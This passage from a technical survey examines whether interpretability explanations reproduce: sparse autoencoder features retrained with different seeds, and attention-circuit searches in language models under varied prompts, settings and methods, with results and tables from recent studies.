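None of the benchmark's eight changes was a real shift in the population. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) examined such shifts and found that data from a later period or another place could invalidate advice, and so could corrections to the data.

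Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to putting the whole cost on the applicant. Robust advice steers people towards regions with many approved cases, which often reflect the majority's behaviour. Across 36 datasets, higher survival generally went with a larger gap between groups in the burden of getting approved. They propose that the lender train k equally accurate models at each update and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If one applicant's advice works on a random model with probability p, it works on at least one of k independent models with probability

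1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an applicant's advice has an independent 50% chance of remaining valid under each of ten models, there is a 99.9% chance that it remains valid under at least one. But the lender can deploy only one model for everybody. If ten applicants each had an independent 50% chance, all ten pieces of advice would remain valid under a given model about once in a thousand times, and choosing among ten models would raise that to only 1%. In experiments, Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among 10 or 100 models did raise the share of advice that remained valid, mostly where that share had been middling, but could not always keep everyone's advice valid. Choosing among models also helps applicants only with the lender that does it, whereas clearing the decision boundary by a wide margin gives an applicant a better chance with other lenders too.

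## Sparse autoencoders: do the same features come back?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent a model's internal activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An analyst can retrain the SAE while the language model stays fixed. Retraining the French news classifiers, by contrast, produced different models, so faithful explanations of them had to differ too. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same language model describe the same activations, so any disagreement between them comes from the explanation method.

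### Training an SAE

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small uses 768 of them. They are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE therefore rewrites the list h in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step gives each feature a score of zero or more, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. The second step multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

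Training starts from random weights and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². ReLU SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the scores, much as Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights. TopK SAEs instead keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. The usual measure of faithfulness is the share of the variance in h that the reconstruction explains. Analysts, or another language model, then describe a feature in words based on the texts that activate it.

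An SAE can be compact by having few features active at once or few features in its dictionary. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), 64 of the 16,384 features are active on each token. That is a fairly short description of one token, but the full dictionary has 21 times as many features as there are numbers to explain (768).

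Unlike ridge regression or Lasso, SAE training has many local minima, so the features can change when only the seed does.

### Matching features from two runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A pair usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7.

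Chance matches are very unlikely at the 0.7 threshold. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. Dictionary size therefore does not inflate the score as it does Jaccard similarity. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, because two directions with that similarity are 46 degrees apart, and about half of each one's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) is perpendicular to the other.

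### Thirty percent in a large dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

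Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment, so the exact share is uncertain.

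Training more SAEs reduced the share of features without a counterpart, but with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary still had none in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many SAEs the researchers trained.

Many of the features that did not recur were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested whether it could use the description to pick out texts that activate the feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Shared features scored higher on average, but there were many exceptions. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.865, so an analyst with only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt it, but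 its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

### Smaller dictionaries

Match rates are much higher for smaller dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 features, trained on sentences from the reasoning model ORZ-7B. When this SAE was retrained with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features matched. The table compares these results with those of Paulo and Belrose.

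| Features in dictionary | Share matched | Number matched | Active at once | Source of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | 14 | – | ORZ-7B, by sentence |
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 | 32 | text embeddings |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,560 | 32 | text embeddings |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,900 | 64 | text embeddings |
| 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 | – | Pythia-160M |
| about 131,000 | 30% | 39,000 | – | Llama 3 8B |

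As the dictionary grows, the share of matched features falls but their number rises. A small dictionary is therefore better for a reader who wants to trust a single feature picked at random, and a large one is better for finding as many reproducible features as possible. Large dictionaries also retain many of the features found in small ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features.

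Small dictionaries lose detail. Fifteen directions span at most 15 dimensions, so a 15-feature SAE can't capture most of the variation in activations with thousands of dimensions. A dictionary of 512 features has the same problem with the embeddings, which have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Small dictionaries also blend concepts. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these. On three sets of nested categories (word beginnings, places and species), the two largest dictionaries identified the categories best on average.

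The table doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because its rows also differ in the model, the number of active features and the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's rule was stricter because it used both encoder and decoder directions. When they varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M, the overlap fell as the dictionary grew and also as more features were active. The increase from 32 to 64 active features may therefore explain part of the drop in overlap between dictionary sizes of 4,096 and 32,768.

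Gerasimov and colleagues found no single trend when they increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features in three layers of three language models. The share of features that came back in nearly every run fell in seven of the nine cases and rose in two. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 42% to 63%. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because two of their tables give 45% and 52% for what seems to be the same GPT-2 set-up. The layer could matter more than the dictionary size. With 16,384 features, 22% of the features in layer 4 of GPT-2 almost never came back, compared with 3% in layer 10.

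### Is there a true list of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, and not a complete list of the features that the model really uses. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list may exist and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. Their theorem assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, the true features. It also assumes that the SAE has the right number of active features and comes close to the lowest possible error. An SAE with m features then recovers every true feature whose frequency p satisfies

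p ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all true features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant.

Suppose a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The number of features the guarantee covers then grows in proportion to √m. Increasing the dictionary size from 512 to 32,768 multiplies m by 64, so the guarantee covers eight times as many features but only an eighth of the previous share of the dictionary. A falling match rate is therefore compatible with a true list, but equally compatible with there being no such list, so match rates alone can't settle the disagreement.

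### More data

A large dictionary may also need more training data before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference SAEs in reconstruction, but their features needed much more data to converge. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's definition was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

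Even these figures may overstate how well features reproduce with a new seed. The paper lists three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With more than 16,000 features, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found reproducible features. More data won't make every feature reproducible either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of features that almost never came back levelled off at about 8%.

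### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With only two SAEs, a feature either has a match or it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, which let them estimate a probability for each feature. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. If X of them did, the estimated reappearance probability is

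p̂ = X / 95.

A feature counted as stable if p̂ was at least 0.95, meaning it came back in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and as unstable if p̂ was at most 0.05 (at most four SAEs). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The average p̂ was 0.75, so two of these SAEs shared about three quarters of their features, compared with 30% in Llama. The smaller dictionary, the different model and the matching rule, which used only the decoder directions, may all have contributed to this difference.

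Stable features carried most of the useful signal. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for this difference by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations. An analyst who wants to know what matters most to the model therefore loses less from instability than one would expect from the raw match rates.

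Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling, such as words that start with "wr", while descriptions of stable features were more often about phrases and grammar, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, against 11% for stable features. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable. Someone with a single SAE could therefore make a reasonable guess about which features would come back, at least in this model.

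### Different features, same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are not just noise. In their view, different runs often find the same region of the activation space but divide it up differently. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

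These are also perpendicular to one another and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none of the features match. This is the same problem as replacing 3x₁ with 3x₂, except that the alternatives are mixtures instead of near-copies.

The researchers tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional data with known true features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane came back only about 25% of the time.

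For GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. The main directions among one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. Some of this overlap is expected because the unstable features effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, and even random subspaces of that size overlap a good deal. In a second, more convincing test, a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE did about as well on SAEs with other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

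A recurring subspace is also much less useful to a reader than a recurring feature. A feature can have a short description, such as "words that start with wr", but nobody can describe several hundred dimensions in a few words, so the more reproducible account here is less compact.

### Fewer active features

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any score below it to zero. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work well with several numbers of active features. The table shows some of the results.

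| Type | Active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among TopK SAEs, cutting the number of active features from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable features from 50% to 62% but lowered the variance explained from 90.2% to 86.2%. On this comparison alone, the more compact explanation is more reproducible but less accurate.

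Comparing SAEs with similar accuracy reverses the result. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 both explain about 86% of the variance, but the less compact ReLU SAE has more stable features (76% against 62%) and far fewer unstable ones. JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the accuracy of TopK with 80 and is also more stable. How an SAE limits the number of active features therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number itself. TopK has an all-or-nothing cut-off at the kth place, much like best-subset selection, which Breiman classed as unstable. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this cut-off worsens the problem of local minima.

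This may explain why some earlier studies were more encouraging. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work found more than 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. Changing the type of SAE is one way to gain stability. Another, which Gerasimov and colleagues also used, is to pool stable features from several runs, but this requires several times as much training.

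### Readable features from a random network

A readable description is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still got plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this result and repeated their own procedure on an untrained GPT-2 to see whether such features recur.

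Many features of the random network again had descriptions that scored highly. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the model has learned nothing. But most of these features did not reappear with a new seed. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group.

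Retraining the SAE thus exposed a problem that reading the descriptions would not have revealed. The control also makes it unlikely that the trained model's features recur only because the SAEs were trained on the same text, since the random network's SAEs also shared their training text. But it doesn't show that every recurring feature plays a part in the model's computation.

### Steady averages and changing features

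A summary score for a whole dictionary can stay nearly the same even when many individual features change. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries with three seeds on artificial data whose true features were known. They measured how similar each true feature was to the closest learned one. The average similarity differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but 55% of the true features counted as recovered with one seed and not with another.

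A figure this high doesn't mean the dictionaries are bad. If every feature had an independent 75% chance of recovery in each run, the share with a mixed record over three runs would be 1 − 0.75³ − 0.25³ = 56%, while each run would still recover about 75% of the features. Some of the changes may also be small movements across the threshold, which was stricter than 0.7. Tajfar and Tajfar did not test real language models, so the 55% illustrates what can happen but is not an estimate for them. A claim about one particular feature, such as one for deception, needs evidence that this feature recurs, which the dictionary's average score does not provide.

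Matching directions may not be enough for someone who plans to edit the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with two networks that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer and recorded the change in the network's output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. The pair passed if

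‖second change − first change‖² ≤ 0.25 · ‖first change‖².

| Network and layer | Features in dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance. Halving the dictionary from 6,144 to 3,072 features raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%. As with the text embeddings, the number of reproducible features changed much less than their share. If the sampled features were typical, about 2,500 features would pass in the larger dictionary and about 2,100 in the smaller one.

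The usual threshold of 0.7 was too lenient for this purpose. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed the test. When Li looked for thresholds that would predict a pass, the best value for the decoder directions was 0.96. Two features can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so Li also compared what each feature added at the layer where it was removed. This comparison mispredicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs, against 3.4% for the similarity thresholds, and it doesn't require running the rest of the network.

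Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, each used about 80 times, and more varied data might have raised the pass rates. The test also compared only two runs at a time. Only 8% of the sampled features in layer 6 of DINOv2 passed with all four other seeds, compared with 58% in layer 11 with the smaller dictionary.

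## Small circuits in language models and whether they recur

An analyst can repeat a circuit search on the same language model, just as they can retrain an SAE on it. Any disagreement between the results then comes from the search, its settings or the prompts. Most of the evidence on whether circuits recur comes from repeated searches like these, and there is much less on whether they recur when the language model itself is retrained.

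### Finding a circuit

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of ordinary neurons that process each word position separately). An edge connects each component to any later one that takes its output as input. To find the edges that matter for the Mary and John sentence that Wang and colleagues studied, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "John" so that the sentence no longer implies "Mary". They then replace the signal on one edge in the original run with the signal from the corrupted run. If the model still favors "Mary" as strongly as before, that edge mattered little.

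ACDC, an automated method from 2023, tests the edges one at a time. It removes edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_model ‖ p_{C∖{e}}) < τ,

where KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold set by the analyst. Testing every edge is slow, so a faster method, EAP-IG, estimates each edge's effect from gradients, averages the estimates over several steps between the two prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. With either method, the analyst then runs the model with only the circuit's edges intact and checks whether it can still do the task.

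The result depends heavily on these choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied ACDC to five Pythia models and found that moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three. EAP-IG circuits of the same size had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28–0.60 with the ACDC circuits and were far less accurate.

The final check of a circuit can also be lenient, because many researchers leave intact every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a small core of edges that had appeared under all their conditions. Accuracy was about 12% when they kept only those edges, but 85 percentage points higher under the lenient check. Much of a compact circuit's apparent faithfulness may therefore come from edges outside the circuit.

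### Several circuits can pass the same test

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study by Méloux and co-workers (2025), who trained very small networks on true-or-false functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. A single network often had several circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

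Redundancy can lead a search to different circuits. If either of two paths is enough, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. A slight change in the prompts can also determine which path remains, just as a slight change in the data determines whether Lasso keeps x₁ or x₂.

Larger models show signs of such near-ties. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to rank the edges that ACDC had selected. Of the edges selected for only one kind of prompt, 59–84% ranked below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while those selected for every kind of prompt typically ranked well above it.

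### New prompts, new circuits

Méloux and co-workers later found that EAP-IG can return substantially different circuits for a new sample of prompts or a rewording of the same ones. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give a different explanation for each case in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

They attribute part of the variation between samples to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds up the results.

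Suppose edge A's signal rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where each unit adds 1 to the output, and by 0.1 in the second half, where each unit adds 5. Its true effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. CEAP gives it that score, but EAP-IG gives it 1 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Edge B's signal rises by 1 and adds 2 per unit throughout, so its true effect and both its scores are 2. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges in the order of their true effects when the effects of different branches add together.

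A test of two methods, CEAP and EAP-IG, used four language models and four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Some of the instability could therefore be avoided without losing faithfulness.

Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the possible wordings are endless.

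Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, since redundant paths could also produce it. Wu and colleagues give one example of a practical difference. They used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

Comparing faithfulness between sentences can also mislead. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|, where Q is how much the preference for the correct answer changes between the corrupted and original prompts. If the model's preference changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.70, unfaithfulness is 0.125. If they change by 0.01 and 0.11, the difference is still 0.10, but unfaithfulness is 10. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. A small circuit can therefore look better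 than a larger one because of how the score is calculated.

### Do sparse models have one circuit per task?

Gao and co-workers trained weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero, and found smaller circuits for individual tasks. If sparsity left room for only one way to do a task, different wordings should lead to the same circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this on two coding tasks: choosing between single and double quotation marks, and choosing between "else" and "elif".

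Sparser models still used different circuits for different wordings of the same task. These circuits overlapped more than in denser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a comparable extent. Wu and colleagues suggest that more components may serve several functions, rather than the model finding one general solution for each task. A simpler possibility is that a sparse model has fewer useful connections to choose from, so any two circuits are more likely to share some.

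This comparison varied the wording and the sparsity but not the training seed, so it doesn't show whether a weight-sparse model would develop the same small circuits if retrained.

### 15,840 versions of one analysis

Mahale tested how much a circuit depends on the analyst who finds it. Developers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union must document how their systems work, and a circuit would be useful for this only if another competent analyst reached a compatible conclusion. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. The combinations varied the search method, how edges were removed, the corrupted prompts, the success measure, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts.

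More than half of the combinations (8,279) produced no circuit that met the threshold. Of the 7,561 short statements describing the circuits that met it, 41% were "early layers, distributed" and 28% were "late layers, sparse". Mahale's most lenient standard for official documentation required 80% agreement.

No single choice caused most of the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success lowered the flip rate the most, from 73% to 59%. Fixing the seed, which controls the prompt sample in this study of one fixed model, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

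The median overlap between two circuits was only 4% of their combined edges, but this partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.001. Mahale's counts of circuits by size imply that 47% of all pairs differ so much in size that their overlap cannot exceed 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size share edges. For pairs that differ greatly in size, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one would be a fairer measure.

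The statements allow a comparison at equal size. The table shows how often two circuits of the same size gave different statements.

| Edges | Number of circuits | Discovered circuits that disagreed | Random circuits that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
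| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges disagreed less often than random ones, so the search found real structure. But two 10-edge circuits still gave different statements almost half the time, so being small did not make them reproducible. Disagreement also showed no clear trend between 10 and 2,000 edges.

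Circuits with 5,000 or more edges agree perfectly, but so do random circuits of that size, because the statements are too coarse to distinguish them. Two such circuits could differ in thousands of edges and still have the same description, so the perfect agreement is not evidence that large circuits are better.

These large circuits also lower Mahale's summary figure. The average disagreement at equal size was 27%, but about two fifths of the pairs in that average had at least 5,000 edges and never disagreed. Without them, the average calculated from the table is 45%.

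Size also explains some of the contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers", because the 10,000-edge circuits must all be labelled "early layers", while the circuits labelled "late layers" are small. But when Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the layers still differed in 27% of pairs.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Circuits that share few edges may still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must predict D. They used words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions and each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three separate samples, which gave 75 circuits.

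The table compares circuits from different samples of the same condition. The chance-corrected index is calculated from the average overlap and the average circuit size. The last column shows a circuit's accuracy on another sample divided by its accuracy on its own sample.

| Model | Edges in circuit (approx.) | Share of all edges | Jaccard similarity | Chance-corrected index | Relative accuracy |
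|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 410 | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 1,410 | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 3,550 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 910 | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,260 | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.017 |

The link between compactness and stability depends on how size is measured. Circuits with fewer edges tended to be more reproducible, but those that kept a smaller share of their model's edges tended to be less reproducible. Neither pattern isolates the effect of circuit size, because each row is a different model and the smallest model performed the task poorly.

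Accuracy hardly changed between samples, even when the circuits shared few edges. The same was largely true between frequency bands. Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, keeping only the core of edges common to all five conditions reduced accuracy, but the edges selected in at least three conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the loss. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits and that structural differences alone don't show that the mechanisms differ. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

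They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. The rules were to copy a word from the prompt or to recall an answer memorised in training. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

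Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. In GPT-2, two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated (Cohen's kappa was 0.015).

The reply is weaker for small circuits, because Mahale's least accurate groups were right on only about 51% of examples. Circuits that barely do the task can't show whether two working circuits use the same mechanism. Among the larger circuits, accuracy reached 95% but kappa was still below 0.05, so they made their few errors on different examples. They might have different mechanisms, or they might each leave out different minor parts of the same one.

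Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits for the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples by chance, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The reported circuits have roughly these accuracies, so their agreement adds little evidence for a common mechanism. The best evidence is that the shared edges recover nearly all of the accuracy.

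Even high accuracy on every kind of prompt can't rule out separate mechanisms. If a model had two independent ways of copying a word, a circuit for either would work on all the prompts. The two-rule experiment does not cover this case, because neither of its mechanisms could replace the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results don't establish whether the models contain several independent pathways.

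In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found circuits in image models for recognising individual classes of object, such as corgis. Circuits found for the same class using different samples of images had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6–0.8. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the model and suggest treating the result as a distribution of plausible circuits.

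### Training a model to have smaller circuits

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, changes the model so that a smaller circuit is enough. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Remove the weakest, at first 30% of them.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's outputs.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

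The experiments covered eight models and four tasks. The adapted models' circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 model-task combinations. Repeating the same rounds without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average than the adapted ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

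Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits that were small enough to check exhaustively, with at most 13 edges each. In 11 of them, no smaller subset could do the task. Most of the others had one to three removable edges, but one had 12 edges when three were enough.

A circuit that passes this test may not be unique. The test covers only subsets of that circuit, so a different circuit elsewhere in the model could be just as small and work just as well, as with the lender's two minimal reasons for approval.

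Senthil Kumar trained the adapter with three seeds for each combination and compared the resulting circuits. The table gives medians for each task, and the last column covers only circuits small enough for the exhaustive test.

| Task | Edges in circuit | Jaccard similarity between seeds | Share of smaller circuit inside larger | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 38 | 0.53 | 93% | 2 of 7 |
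| Subject-verb agreement | 234 | 0.68 | 89% | none small enough |
| Repeated words | 98 | 0.83 | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Python documentation | 497 | 0.76 | 94% | 3 of 6 |

All these overlaps are at least 45 times what chance would produce. But the Mary and John circuits were both the smallest and the least similar between seeds, so smaller circuits were not generally more reproducible. Between two seeds, the larger circuit contained most of the smaller one, which suggests that the runs found the same core and differed in how many extra edges they kept. In one Llama model, the three seeds gave circuits of 8, 10 and 267 edges for the same task. Even if all 8 edges were among the 267, the Jaccard similarity of those two circuits would be only about 0.03.

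Leftover edges may also explain why similarity between seeds differs across tasks. Similarity was higher on tasks where more of the tested circuits were exactly minimal. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and only the smallest circuits were tested.

The stopping point can vary even when the seed stays the same. When Senthil Kumar repeated 23 runs of an earlier, coarser version with the same seeds, most gave exactly the same result, but one circuit had 67 edges instead of 18, with similar accuracy.

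The models adapted to have smaller circuits predicted text less well. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9% higher, and they were five to seven percentage points less accurate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The circuits still gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. In GPT-2, however, the circuit for the Mary and John task was incomplete, omitting nine of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, including three of the eight backup heads.

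Whether a small circuit works also depends on what replaces the missing edges, so a circuit that is minimal under one test may not be sufficient under another. These experiments replaced them with signals from a corrupted prompt. When Senthil Kumar used average activations instead, a 64-edge circuit for Python documentation in Gemma 3 1B got every answer wrong.

### Training the language model again

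All three of Senthil Kumar's seeds started from the same pretrained model, so much of the similarity between runs could come from shared weights, as with the frozen CamemBERT classifiers. Retraining the whole language model would be a harder test. Senthil Kumar cites work by Bali and co-workers on attention heads as evidence that circuits can vary when a model is retrained.

Researchers comparing circuits between separately trained models also need to match the attention heads by what they do first, because the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of features in an SAE. Without this matching, two identical circuits could seem to have nothing in common.

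A mechanism may be more stable than the components that carry it out. Tigges and co-workers (2024), as described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, followed two circuits through the training of Pythia models and across models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their algorithms stayed much the same, although individual components changed. This is encouraging, but stages of one training run have more in common than separate runs do.

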